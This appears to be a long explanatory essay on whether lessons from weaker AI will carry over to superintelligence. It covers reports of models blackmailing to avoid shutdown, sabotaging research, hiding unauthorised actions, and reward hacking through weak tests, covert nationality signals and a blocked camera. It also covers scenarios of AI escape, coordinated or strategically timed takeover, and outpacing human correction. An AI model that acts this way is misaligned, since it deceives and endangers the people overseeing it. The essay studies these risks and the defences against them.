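Few people dispute that it would be unsafe to practise on an AI that could kill everyone. The debate is mostly about how much that AI will differ from the ones people have tested, and how well safety methods will work despite the differences.

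Yudkowsky's essay illustrates the difference with an example. Lending a man ten dollars does not show whether he can be trusted with a billion, even though he is the same man both times, because he can work out when stealing would be worthwhile. An AI that reasons well will likewise know that it cannot overpower anyone during a safe experiment, so its good behaviour there may be sincere or may only reflect a lack of opportunity.

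In 2022 Yudkowsky added that an AI can pretend to share its developers' aims only once it is clever enough to think of doing so. If this problem arises about as early as the typical one, he argued, roughly half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after it. Researchers could try to produce the later problems deliberately in weaker AI, but they would have to predict them correctly, succeed in producing them, and find solutions that still worked in the stronger AI.

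He does not think alignment is impossible. He wrote that people with unlimited retries would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed. He also set a low standard for success, since he would accept a method with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

The 2025 book praises researchers who try to read an AI's internal workings, but warns that seeing a dangerous thought is not enough to know how to build an AI that won't have it. A developer could therefore notice a problem in time, and even understand it, but still be unable to correct it.

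### Small errors and gradual change

*Irretrievability* argues that a project can depend on a single attempt even when most of its parts do not, in reply to the common objection that most mistakes with AI are survivable. A new shoe company can redesign its shoe as often as it likes, but it usually gets only one chance to succeed before its money runs out. Similarly, Mars Observer's controllers no doubt fixed some faults during the eleven months before they lost the spacecraft.

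Another objection is that AI will become dangerous gradually, giving people time to learn. The essay answers that German battalions also crossed the French border one after another, but France had no time between one battalion and the next to rebuild the Maginot Line or bring back its mobile reserve.

Yudkowsky reasons similarly about proposed safeguards. Wings hold an aeroplane up but don't remove its weight, so it will fall if they stop working. Engineers could repair many of Viking 1's faults by sending it new software, until one update turned its antenna away from Earth. Using several AIs to keep one another in check may lower the chance of disaster, but developers will not get another try if the whole arrangement fails.

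These replies rebut the view that the danger disappears just because errors are small or change is gradual, but they do not establish that the danger is large. Wings keep nearly all aeroplanes in the air, and the essay's comparison leaves open how good the wings will be. Gradual change could also give researchers a long series of AIs to study, each only a little more capable than the last, a benefit the battalions do not illustrate.

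### What Christiano and Marks expect weaker AI to teach

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI systems could seize power abruptly and leave people little chance to resist, that no current plan for aligning AI is likely to work without a lot of revision, and that people have to get alignment right on the first critical attempt. But he objects that Yudkowsky often moves from this last claim to a different one, that people cannot learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before that attempt.

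Christiano expects researchers to learn a great deal. They can already build small models of alignment failures, and they have standards for understanding an AI's internals that they cannot yet meet, so they can tell whether they are making progress. He thinks the greater difficulty is institutional. Companies will probably be able to sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failure will not force them to solve it before they continue, and nobody will tell them which experiments resemble the real danger.

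He also denies that safety methods will have to survive one enormous leap in ability. Developers keep training their systems as ability gradually rises, so each new AI needs to inherit good behaviour from one that is only slightly weaker. This is a serious objection, because most methods are more likely to survive a small change than a large one. But an AI's opportunities can change faster than its abilities. If a company gives control of its research to a model that scores only slightly higher than its predecessor on every test, that model may have its first real chance to take over.

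Christiano replies that problems that appear late add less to the danger than they seem to. If researchers fail to stop AI from feigning good behaviour, everyone may die whatever the other problems are. If they succeed, they can study the remaining problems without being deceived by the AI. This argument depends on researchers knowing whether they have succeeded, since a team that wrongly believed it had ended the pretence would also trust all its later experiments.

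His last reason for hope is that he expects AI systems to speed up alignment research considerably before they become catastrophically dangerous. He thinks people can usually check a research proposal more easily than they can come up with one.

Sam Marks, who now works on alignment at Anthropic, raised a similar objection in 2022. AIs may start trying to deceive people before they are any good at it, and researchers could learn from the failed attempts as investigators learn from near misses in aviation. Yudkowsky's argument requires that, for at least one lethal problem, the AI first tries when it is already able to succeed.

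### First attempts that succeed

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, asks how much the idea of a first critical attempt proves. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is making such an attempt, because if the water contained deadly poison, he could not learn from the mistake. Nobody worries, because the water almost certainly isn't poisoned. By definition, nobody gets to learn from an existential catastrophe, so every existential risk has this form, however likely or unlikely the catastrophe is.

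Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some of the scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In his paper, Bostrom counts this as the first existential risk that people created, because they could not be certain at the time that it wouldn't happen. Nobody could rehearse the test at full scale. It went safely because igniting the atmosphere later turned out to be physically impossible, as the physicists had good theoretical grounds for thinking.

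Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time even when failure is quite possible, as they did with the Moon landing. They do this by practising where less is at stake, in conditions similar enough to the real ones. NASA sent a crew round the Moon in December 1968. The following May, another crew flew a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface and back. By July 1969, only the last part of the descent, the landing and the take-off were new. NASA had also redesigned the spacecraft using what it learned from a 1967 launch pad fire that killed three astronauts.

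The landing is good evidence that rehearsal can prepare people for a first attempt. But it was not strictly a critical attempt, because NASA could have tried again after losing a crew. The Moon also did not behave differently during the rehearsals. Carlsmith recognises this problem. He thinks much of the worry about first critical attempts is about whether people can learn enough from safer settings, and he considers it particularly important that AIs might actively work against efforts to learn about their motives.

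*Irretrievability* argues instead that good engineers succeed because they turn down most projects. They attempt what established science implies should work, and then struggle to make it work in practice. If asked to make a contagious virus that safely stopped ageing, they would refuse, because no theory describes what the finished virus would look like. Yudkowsky thinks scientists understand ageing much better than anyone understands what happens inside a language model. On this view, AI developers resemble people who would accept the virus project, so the success of the Moon landing is no reason to expect them to succeed.

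That comparison is strong on theory, since nobody can calculate from first principles how an AI will behave, the way physicists could calculate whether air would burn. But engineers have often made things reliable by testing them long before they had a full theory, and the two sides disagree about how much testing can achieve here. Carlsmith's later essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), makes this problem the centre of his plan. He calls situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs", and wants to start with an AI that follows instructions on safe inputs and end with one that also behaves well on dangerous ones. He also distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage and doubts that all of them are inevitable.

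### Whether anybody can say how much is enough

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay argued about whether his critics had misunderstood him. In 2022 he had written that people can "gather all sorts of information" from weaker systems, so he never literally held that they would learn nothing. But the rest of his list was so negative about the value of that information that Christiano's version of his view was at most a mild exaggeration.

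One defender in the discussion of the essay imagines that Alice asks whether she and Bob will sell enough paintings to cover this month's rent, and Bob complains that she is ignoring how sales help to pay rent. Bob has missed her question, which is whether the sales will be enough. Similarly, Yudkowsky can agree that experiments on weaker AI are extremely valuable and still expect them not to be enough.

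The comparison also exposes a weakness in his case. Alice could answer her question by adding up the sales and looking at the rent. Another reader, apparently named Ryan, pointed out that the essay gives no way to estimate the equivalent of either amount for AI. Mars Observer shows that a team with excellent physics and years of preparation can still fall short, but not how much of the safety training given to one AI will carry over to a more powerful one.

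In the same discussion, Marks restated his view that each level of AI capability carries some probability of an irreversible catastrophe. Earlier work on weaker AI can change that probability substantially, so a forecast that leaves out this work will be much worse. How much the work helps depends on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how closely the weaker AI resembles the stronger AI. He expects the danger to recur a limited number of times, until either a catastrophe happens or people hand over to AIs that can manage the problem from then on.

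If the attempts are independent and the chances of failure are p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of surviving n of them is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

A reader named Daniel, who has run war games at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guessed that a single critical attempt might succeed two times in three if the only difficulty were the usual over-optimism about projects. If the risk of failure stayed at one in three, two such attempts would both succeed 44 per cent of the time, and five would all succeed 13 per cent of the time. If each success taught people enough to halve the next risk, the chance of all five succeeding would be 48 per cent. If preparation cut the risk to one in ten from the beginning, that chance would be 59 per cent, even with no further learning.

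These figures are illustrations, since nobody knows the true risks and the attempts would probably not be independent. But they show why "only one try" and "we can learn from weaker AI" are both compatible with a wide range of forecasts. Daniel put the chance of failure on the companies' current course at 80 or 90 per cent, mainly because they are racing one another and understand their systems poorly. He put the overall danger lower because governments might agree on rules.

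Daniel also suggested treating "first" as a matter of degree. The first rocket to reach orbit flew in conditions that no rocket had flown in before. A capsule built exactly like ten that have already flown safely to the International Space Station is hardly a first attempt, even with new astronauts aboard. A new AI is more like the first rocket if it has a new design, can tell tests from real use, or may change its mind after working for months among thousands of copies of itself. Realistic tests that it can't recognise would make it more like the capsule. Monitoring and backup defences would help differently, by making a failure less likely to be final.

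### What carried over in Anthropic's experiments

Experiments now provide some evidence on carry-over. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that AI models from several companies would sometimes blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem in Anthropic's Claude 4 models mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary conversations. It was good enough for models that mostly chatted, but it did not carry over well when Claude used software tools on its own.

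Safety training had therefore failed when conditions changed, much as Yudkowsky predicts, and the researchers could study the failure because it was harmless. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of material and measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of invented dilemma, involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
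|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same explained examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on examples of good conduct alone made surprisingly little difference, even though the examples closely resembled the test, but examples that included reasons worked much better. Training on advice to users worked as well as the largest set of explained examples while using about a twenty-eighth as much material, even though in these conversations a human faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. The model trained on advice also did best overall in a broader automated audit, which covered many situations unlike the three dilemmas.

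The quality of the advice mattered greatly. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent, hardly lower than with no extra training.

The same contrast appeared in models that Anthropic had released. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and the model almost never chose blackmail there. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods. A company that looked only at the blackmail test would have thought it had solved the problem, when its training had mostly hidden it.

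In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, though the stories were not about blackmail. With smaller models, they found that similar improvements survived later reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on tasks meant to teach harmlessness. Rewarding a model for winning by any means would have been a harder test.

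These results support Christiano and Marks on one important point. Researchers learned from a survivable failure, and what they learned worked in settings quite different from the training. The study also supports some of Yudkowsky's suspicion of tests, because the most obvious remedy improved the test score but did little to improve behaviour elsewhere. Marks, who was debating this question, co-wrote the study.

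The work by Kutasov and colleagues is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. Most of their experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and they have no systematic evidence on how the methods work as models grow. They write that aligning superintelligent AI is still an unsolved problem, and that their audits cannot rule out every situation in which Claude might choose a catastrophic action. They used models trained before the blackmail test became public so that the models could not have read about it, but a superintelligence might recognise such a test without having read about it.

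### Later evidence from 2026

Seven months later, in December, another Anthropic researcher was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues highlighted the methods that had worked best after many attempts, while Lindsey described how such training often turns out. Together, they suggest that alignment training can generalize well but that developers can't yet count on it.

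Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, now spends much of its effort finding the causes of such incidents. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes this work harder because investigators have less to read afterwards. OpenAI has likewise reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

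A failure can be useful even if investigators never find its cause. After losing Mars Observer, NASA learned to keep transmitters on during critical events. But researchers who don't know why a model misbehaved have little basis for predicting whether its successor will do the same. They can train against the behaviour and test again, as KataGo's developer did, but they may find that they have fixed only the cases they trained on.

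Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, tested something closer to Christiano's hope that AI would help with the research. They had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten known problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it in runs of about half an hour on a single chip. The best methods also reduced the problem on a test the agents had not used and in longer simulated conversations, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods did better than those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

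This is direct evidence that a lesson from one model can help with a larger one. But Chen and colleagues chose problems with public benchmarks, where anyone can see whether a remedy works. They did so partly because an automated researcher is safer on such problems than on tasks where people have to judge its work and may miss its errors. Detecting an AI that hides its aims is one of those more dangerous tasks. Anthropic also notes that the study did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally receive.

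In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from an internal Anthropic document, evhub (2025) judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. Someone who expects new problems to appear in more capable models can consistently hold both views, and good behaviour today does little to show whether future models will be aligned.

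Better experiments could narrow the disagreement, though they could not include an AI that was really able to take over. Before adding new safety training to each generation of models, a developer could measure how much of the old training still works, and publish the failures along with the successes. Steady results over many generations would favour Christiano's picture of small steps. Yudkowsky's picture would gain support if a remedy worked for several generations and then failed suddenly when a model gained a new ability or more freedom to act.

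Even discouraging results would be valuable before anyone builds a superintelligence, because developers could still decide to wait. But they would have to act on what they learned. In several of the war games that Daniel describes, the AIs said they could not reliably align the next generation and needed more time. The people playing the company heads replied that their rivals would not wait, and ordered the AIs to carry on.

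## Superintelligent AI: whether there would be time to respond

People who learn too little from weaker AI might still stop a dangerous AI after it has acted. Railway recovered PocketOS's data days after it seemed lost, and Joffre stopped the Germans after losing the opening battles. Whether people could do the same against a superintelligence depends partly on speed and partly on whether they would still control what they needed for the recovery.

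### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith describes four positions from which AIs could disempower humanity. The last column of the table follows from his definitions.

| Kind of advantage | What it would take to disempower people | When people could still correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent tries, without help from other AIs | Before it tries |
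| Coordination | Several agents agree to try together | Before they agree, or while they are still planning |
| Short-term correlation | Several agents seek power separately within a short period | In the days between the first attempt and the last |
| Long-term correlation | Several agents seek power separately over a long period | In the months after each attempt |

An AI with a unilateral advantage would, by definition, succeed if it tried to take over. People might notice the attempt within minutes and understand it within hours, but nothing they could then do would stop it. A slower takeover would only give them longer to understand it. They would have to act earlier, before the AI gained the advantage or before it decided to use it. After it gained the advantage but before it decided to use it, they could still switch it off if it did not object to a shutdown or did not expect one.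 But an AI that wanted power and expected a shutdown would have a reason to act first. Carlsmith adds that people may not know when an AI has gained this advantage.

In practice the advantage would be a matter of degree. Carlsmith expects a succession of AIs, each more likely than the last to succeed if it tried. A quick response might still stop an AI with a 60 per cent chance of success. He thinks people should try to prevent any single AI from getting into this position, by keeping power widely spread and defences strong.

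Those same defences could create the coordination advantage. People might need superintelligent AIs to guard their networks against a superintelligent hacker, to supervise AI assistants, or to oppose an enemy's automated army. Together, these AIs could become more powerful than the people they protect. People would need to stop them while they were still planning, and would notice the planning only if they could read the AIs' messages. Denying the AIs private channels might prevent coordination altogether. Carlsmith considers this a promising defence against AIs that are only somewhat superhuman, but a difficult one against highly superintelligent AIs that work in ways people cannot follow.

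AIs that act separately send each other no messages that people could intercept, so the first warning is the first attempt. Carlsmith imagines one AI escaping from a laboratory and copying itself across data centres in one country, and another later doing the same elsewhere, perhaps without knowing about the first. If the second escapes a few days later, people will still be working out what the first has done. If it escapes six months later, they may have regained full control and fixed the weakness that both AIs would have used. Understanding an attempt afterwards is therefore most useful when attempts are spread over a long period. People would still have to recover fully from each attempt before the next, and a longer period also allows more attempts.

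Many AIs would be unlikely to act in the same week unless something prompted them all. A war or natural disaster could prompt them by weakening everyone's defences at once. One AI's bid for power could also prompt the others to act.

### A race between damage and correction

In *recursive self-improvement*, AI helps to build its own successors, and a small flaw in its aims could grow with each generation. *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025) offers a hopeful comparison with spaceflight. Tiny errors in a rocket's course would grow on the way to Mars, so engineers measure the course and fire the thrusters to correct it. Developers might likewise keep a self-improving AI on course without getting everything right at the start.

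A critic in the discussion under *Maintaining alignment during RSI as a feedback control* replied that navigators know the relevant physics and can calculate their course, while nobody knows the corresponding laws for self-improving AI. This is a serious difficulty, but control does not always require a full theory. A thermostat keeps a room warm without any model of the room, though it needs a working thermometer. Developers would need an equally reliable measure of an AI's aims, and an AI that hides its aims would try to prevent them from getting one.

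On this view, people lose when errors grow faster than anyone can correct them. As an invented example, suppose an AI secretly controls 100 computers and doubles that number every two days, and that people, once they respond, can win back 5,000 every two days. If they start on day 10, when the AI has 3,200, its total doubles to 6,400 but they cut it to 1,400 by day 12, and by day 14 it has none. If they start on day 12, when it has 6,400, its total doubles to 12,800 and they cut it only to 7,800 by day 14, after which it keeps growing.

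The correction window therefore closes when the AI's computers outnumber those that people can win back in one doubling time. If the AI starts with n computers and doubles its total every d days, and people can win back c computers in d days, they must start before day

d × log₂(c / n)

The logarithm is the number of doublings it takes to get from n to c.

| Invented case | Window closes on day |
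|---|---|
| Doubling every 2 days, people win back 2,500 a day | 11.3 |
| The same, but people can win back ten times as many | 17.9 |
| The same as the first case, but doubling every 4 days | 26.6 |
| The same as the first case, but the AI disables half the response | 9.3 |

Slowing the AI's growth by half gives people about fifteen more days, while a tenfold larger response gives them fewer than seven. In the first case, a team that needs six days to notice the problem, three to understand it and two to start responding will just be in time. If understanding takes five days, the team will be too late. It could skip the diagnosis by using a remedy that doesn't require one, such as disconnecting whole networks, but only if the disruption were bearable.

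Real events might be easier or harder to respond to. The AI might run out of computers it could break into. Or it might stay hidden until it was strong enough to attack the people and equipment needed for the response, just as the German tanks attacked a French armoured division while it was refuelling.

### Experiments that even a fast thinker has to wait for

An AI that wanted to do without people would have to replace those who make its chips and run its power stations. Yudkowsky has suggested that it could do this with nanobots, molecular machines that copy themselves, and could get them built using only an internet connection. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* disputes this. Engineers can often get a new circuit board to work the first time because they know exactly how every part behaves, but nobody has such well-studied parts for nanomachines.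 Physicists know the underlying laws, but no computer can simulate a large system from them in full detail.

The AI could start from living cells, which already copy themselves, but it would still need research to make them communicate and run complex software. It would have trouble hiding that research, because unrelated experiments would not produce the data it needed. The nanobot essay concludes that an AI's operators could delay this step by years if they wanted to and had some cooperation from the rest of the world. In the meantime, they could study and improve the AI.

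Yudkowsky replied that in 2008 people had told him, on similar grounds, that even a superintelligence could not work out how proteins fold. AlphaFold 2, which is far from superintelligent, has since learned to predict the shapes of many proteins. His reply is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what a superintelligence could never calculate. But AlphaFold learned from a large database of natural protein structures that scientists had already measured, and no such database exists for machines that nobody has built.

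Another reader argued that a design need not depend on exact simulation, and quoted the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, who said that people built bridges long before they could calculate the stresses in them. Early builders did manage without those calculations, but they also learned from bridges that fell down.

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accepts that very fast minds would still have to wait for some experiments. It compares faster thinking to faster travel to the shops. If a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback, a car ten times as fast as the horse cuts it to an hour and twelve minutes, because the hour in the shop stays the same. Very fast minds could shorten their wait by learning more from each experiment and running many at once.

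How long they would still have to wait depends on the technology. *Contra EY* suggests using humanity's fastest engineering projects as a guide, though these show only what humans managed. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that people have thought carefully about how capable AIs might become but not about how difficult particular inventions would be. It proposes examining one technology at a time and specifying exactly what the AIs working on it can do. Until somebody does this for the technologies an AI would need, estimates of months and years are about equally well supported.

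The delay would also apply only to an AI that wanted to do without people. The nanobot essay concedes that an AI could gain control of human institutions by turning people against one another, long before it had any nanobots. The AI would still need some people afterwards, but they might no longer be free to stop it. The essay also lists developments that would shorten the delay, including more automated factories and better robots. The essay dates from May 2023 or earlier, and it claimed its argument would hold for "at least several more years", some of which have now passed.

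### An AI's attempt can fail too

A superintelligence that tried to take over might itself get only one chance, since people would try to shut it down if it failed. Intelligence also isn't enough to win from every position. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, a superintelligence with only its king and pawns loses at chess to an ordinary player with a full set of pieces.

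An AI may be able to delay acting against people until it has more power. If it behaves well, its owners may give it more computers and more authority every year. An AI that reasons well would wait until it was likely to win, so people would face only attempts that had a good chance of succeeding.

Waiting is also risky for the AI, because developers may retrain or replace it, or another AI may act first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI has a 20 per cent chance of success today and would have a 90 per cent chance in two years, but has only a 10 per cent chance of lasting that long with its aims unchanged. Waiting then gives it a 9 per cent chance overall, so it does better to try now, when people will probably defeat it. While developers replace their models often, it is reasonable to hope that an AI would try this early. That hope is weaker if the AI expects its successors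 to share its aims, because it then loses little by leaving the attempt to them.

A failed attempt would be an unmistakable warning, but other developers could still build AIs with the same fault. People would have to defeat those AIs too, unless they used what they had learned to prevent the next attempt.

### Whether other AIs would help

A second AI might help people understand a decisive action much sooner by explaining a plan that would otherwise baffle them, like the air conditioner in Arbital's example. But an explanation might not always work. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether a superintelligence would have abilities that nobody could explain to humans even after they had seen them, just as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee.

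People would also need a way to check the explanation. That would be fairly easy if the second AI named the computers an attacker had taken over, because engineers could inspect them. Checking would be much harder if the AI said a strange new project was harmless. A mistaken or dishonest explanation could use up the time people had left.

Other AIs could also fight the attacker. They would think as fast as it did, which would remove one of the main reasons to expect a response to come too late. But Carlsmith points out that they might join the attack instead. Even AIs that had not planned together could see a rebellion begin and decide to back the likely winner in return for a share of the gains. They might also fear that the rebellion's defeat would make people more suspicious of them. The attack would then grow just as people called on these AIs to defend them. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences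 to reach such bargains among themselves and to see no benefit in including humanity.

Whether the AIs joined would depend on what they wanted. AIs with good aims would refuse, but people who were sure they had such AIs would already have solved much of the alignment problem. Carlsmith suggests relying less on agents for defence and more on tools that people can check, AI systems that do not pursue goals of their own, and technologies that make defending easier than attacking. He still thinks it will be hard to avoid depending on powerful AI agents.

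### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen even if each AI did what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because these systems cannot run without people. In the United States, pay for work accounts for about 60 per cent of economic output and consumer spending for about 70 per cent, so businesses need people both as workers and as customers. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey orders. If AI can do all this work more cheaply, competition will push businesses and governments to replace people, and those that refuse will fall behind.

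The early effects might be pleasant. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise and then collapse before machines have taken over every task. People might also stay rich from investments or state payments while they lost influence over what the economy was for. Later, AI businesses could outbid people for land and energy until people struggled to afford necessities. Anyone who judged the situation by wages would miss the problem while it was easiest to correct. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose tracking other measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AIs make.

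Even if people noticed the process and understood it correctly, they would have to stop it through the same institutions that were ceasing to need them. They might have the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would protect their standard of living. But the government would then depend on AI companies for revenue, and citizens would depend on the government for income. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that are funded by oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. Voters could demand more direct control over the state, but if AIs had come to shape public opinion, that would also give AIs more influence over the state.

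In this case there is no single decisive action. People gradually lose bargaining power as strikes and votes become less effective, until they can no longer reverse the loss. The French in June 1940 also understood their position and could not change it, but they had lost their army within weeks. Here people might understand the danger decades before they lose the power to act on it.

That leaves people more time to respond than in any of the takeover scenarios. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, for example by requiring human oversight of critical decisions or limiting what AIs may own. They expect such limits to be temporary, because the incentive to evade a rule grows with the profit it prevents, and a country that holds back may be overtaken by its rivals. They also say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process altogether.

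Their evidence is mostly historical, since no economy has run without human labour. Oil revenue has not ended democracy everywhere. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, although its democratic institutions were older than its oil industry and it still needs its citizens' work and taxes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, or governments agreed to stop it, people might stay important enough to the economy to defend their other forms of influence. But the argument requires only that more institutions weaken than the rest can make up for.

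### Approving actions in advance

People may have too little time to respond after a decisive action, so they could try to judge it beforehand. But a strongly uncontainable AI could produce bad plans that nobody would recognise as bad without seeing the results. How often this would happen depends partly on how much physics is still undiscovered. People in earlier centuries were unaware of a great deal of physics, but *Strong uncontainability* treats the apparent absence of alien visitors as weak evidence that there is a limit to how much remains undiscovered, since their absence would be harder to explain if physics allowed travel faster than light.

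Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training an AI to stay within the plans that its reviewers can understand. Their target is reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score in a way its designers would not want. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it later. An AI can therefore learn to take a harmless-looking first step that makes a profitable trick possible at the second. The new method changes what each action gets credit for:

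ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, and the overseer must give it without observing what the action leads to. A first step that only sets up a trick therefore earns nothing from what follows, even if the overseer does not detect the trick. The AI has no incentive to learn that step unless the overseer already thinks it is a good idea.

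Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three experiments.

| Task | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Easy tests, and programs that passed them but often did not solve the problem | Better programs, with a lower measured score |
| Remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application, then decide on the loan | Rewritten applications that secretly conveyed nationality | Decisions that did not depend on nationality |
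| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes | Pushing in one box |

The loan experiment shows how hard such a trick can be to spot. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. An AI monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then used the tone to decide. The monitor rarely penalised this. The MONA model scored lower than the cheating model, but about as well as possible without using nationality.

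The protection failed when approval depended on results. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the rewritten application. The model in training learned to signal nationality to the copy, and the hacking returned. An overseer who waits for the outcome gets better information, but in this setting can also teach the AI to deceive by rewarding any trick that produces a good-looking outcome.

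The experiments were small. Two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old language model, and had only two steps, while the third took place on a simple grid. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the grid. In the original data for one version of the task, ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5 per cent of cases, while MONA with perfect approval led to no hacking and to the intended behaviour in 99.9 per cent. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with an overseer that had learned from examples. The best run still had no hacking, but the AI did what was intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It mostly failed at the task, so the absence of hacking proves little. Heath also trained it for only 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original, and longer training might have improved its performance or brought the hacking back.

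Using MONA means giving up some of what makes a superhuman AI valuable. Farquhar and colleagues write that it would be difficult or impossible to achieve AlphaGo's move 37 with MONA, because human overseers would not have foreseen the move's value. They thought the method was probably unnecessary for the AI systems of early 2025 and proposed it for much more capable ones. A company that used it would have to accept a less inventive product than a competitor might sell.

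It also does not protect against harm done in a single step. An AI could still learn to mislead the overseer about the action under review, or act on aims it acquired elsewhere in training. Developers would have to divide its work into steps too small to do unacceptable damage, and Farquhar and colleagues do not know how small those steps would have to be for a strongly superhuman AI.

An overseer who could not judge even small steps might get help from better forecasters, such as a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. That would let the AI use more advanced plans, but the overseer would have to trust the forecasters. In the loan task, traders might spot the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without saying why. The overseer would then unknowingly approve the trick.
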